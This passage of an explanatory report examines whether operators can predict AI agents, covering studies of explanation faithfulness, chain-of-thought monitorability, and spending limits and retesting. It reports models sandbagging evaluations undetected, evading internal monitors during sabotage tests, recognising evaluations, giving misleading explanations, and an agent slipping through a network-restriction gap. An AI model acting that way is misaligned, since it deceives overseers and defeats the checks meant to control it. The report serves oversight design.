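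*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, is more favourable. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, would then predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The two patients differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure, and the pairs came from real data.

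The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs, explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%.

However, the predictors were language models, and an organisation shouldn't expect its operators to improve by a third. By the same formula, the gain for Hong and Roth's human volunteers was 5%. The volunteers predicted an older model on different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Hong and Roth also found that language models benefit more from explanations than people do.

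Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in every family, which they take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so nearly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reading any competent argument for the same answer. An operator who reads an agent's explanation is mostly learning how a sensible model would think about the problem, which helps only when the agent behaves as such a model would.

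An explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in up to 15% of cases with the smallest models and in roughly 6% to 9% with the others. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, the model swerved. At a rate of 7%, an operator who reads 15 explanations a day will see about one such misleading explanation a day and have no way to recognise it.

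Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For one of the two models the researchers checked, even a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 78%.

The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They tested the measure on classification. Extending it to free text remains an open problem, and extending it to an agent that takes thirty steps would be harder.

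### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This looks more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the operator can read it before anything happens. If the parts agent writes "the cheap rotor will be late, so I'll pay for the expensive one", the operator can stop the order. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave predictors the reasoning instead of the explanation, so the reasoning does help with prediction.

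OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra states that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks set by the testers. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

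These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do under instruction. A parts agent has no such instruction. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

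An operator might therefore get fewer unpleasant surprises from Astra but less warning of each one. OpenAI's internal monitoring reads the chain of thought. If the flags in the simulation came from a similar system, their number could have fallen partly because Astra writes down less for the monitor to find. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

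Later designs may produce even less written reasoning for people to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

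For now, a bad plan in the agent's reasoning log is a good reason for operators to stop the agent. They shouldn't treat a harmless-looking log as clearance, because it may be incomplete and is much weaker evidence that the action is safe. Training should include some runs in which the log looks fine but the action is wrong, for the same reason that display tests need false explanations.

### What survives of the training

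Instructors can't teach a language model's decision criteria the way they taught the drone's battery rule. They can still teach regularities that testers have measured, if they also state the test conditions and how often each one held.

Suppose testers want to know whether the parts agent asks before it spends more than $500. They write five versions of the same request and run each one ten times.

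| Request | Asked first, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|
| "Order a replacement rotor" | 10 |
| "We need a new rotor" | 10 |
| "Can you sort out a rotor for drone 4?" | 10 |
| "Rotor on drone 4 is worn, please replace" | 10 |
| "Drone 4 is grounded, get it flying today" | 6 |

The agent asks first 92% of the time on average, but an operator who learned only that figure would be poorly prepared for an emergency, because the agent seems to ask less often when a request is urgent. The testers should check this on several new urgent requests before anyone teaches it. If the pattern holds, operators should learn that the agent nearly always asks first, except under time pressure, when it often doesn't.

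The lesson should also pair tasks that seem similar to people but differ in difficulty for the agent, showing one that it does well beside one that it fails. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that operators will otherwise assume that an agent that succeeds at the first task will succeed at the second. Such pairs might stop operators from relying on similarities that don't predict the agent's performance, though they don't explain how the agent works.

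Restricting what an agent can do reduces how much operators have to predict. If the payment system rejects any order over $500 without a manager's approval, operators don't need to predict whether the agent will ask for approval. They still can't predict what the agent will try, but they know an unapproved order over that limit won't go through.

The limit has to cover the outcome that matters. An agent trying to get a drone flying could place two $300 orders, so a daily spending limit is safer than a limit on each order. Someone also has to test the limit, since even OpenAI left a gap in its network restrictions that an agent got through, according to Digital Trends. A request form with fixed fields for the part, deadline and budget is a simpler kind of bound. It removes much of the variation in wording, so testers can try far more of the possible requests in advance.

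Frequent retesting matters more for a language-model agent than for the drone, because more things can change the agent's behaviour, including a new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool. The organisation should rerun its tests after each of these changes, and also on a schedule if the supplier hosts the model and might alter it without notice.

Retesting an agent is also much easier than retesting a drone, since 300 trial orders could run overnight in a dummy payment system. If the agent asks first in all of 50 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. The trial orders should look like real work, because Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised an evaluation, and a model that recognises one might behave differently.

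Operators also need retesting, with their predictions scored against the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent is inconsistent, the right answer may be a frequency, such as "about six times in ten". If operators still can't predict the agent on some type of task after training, the organisation can require approval for every action in that type of task until they can.
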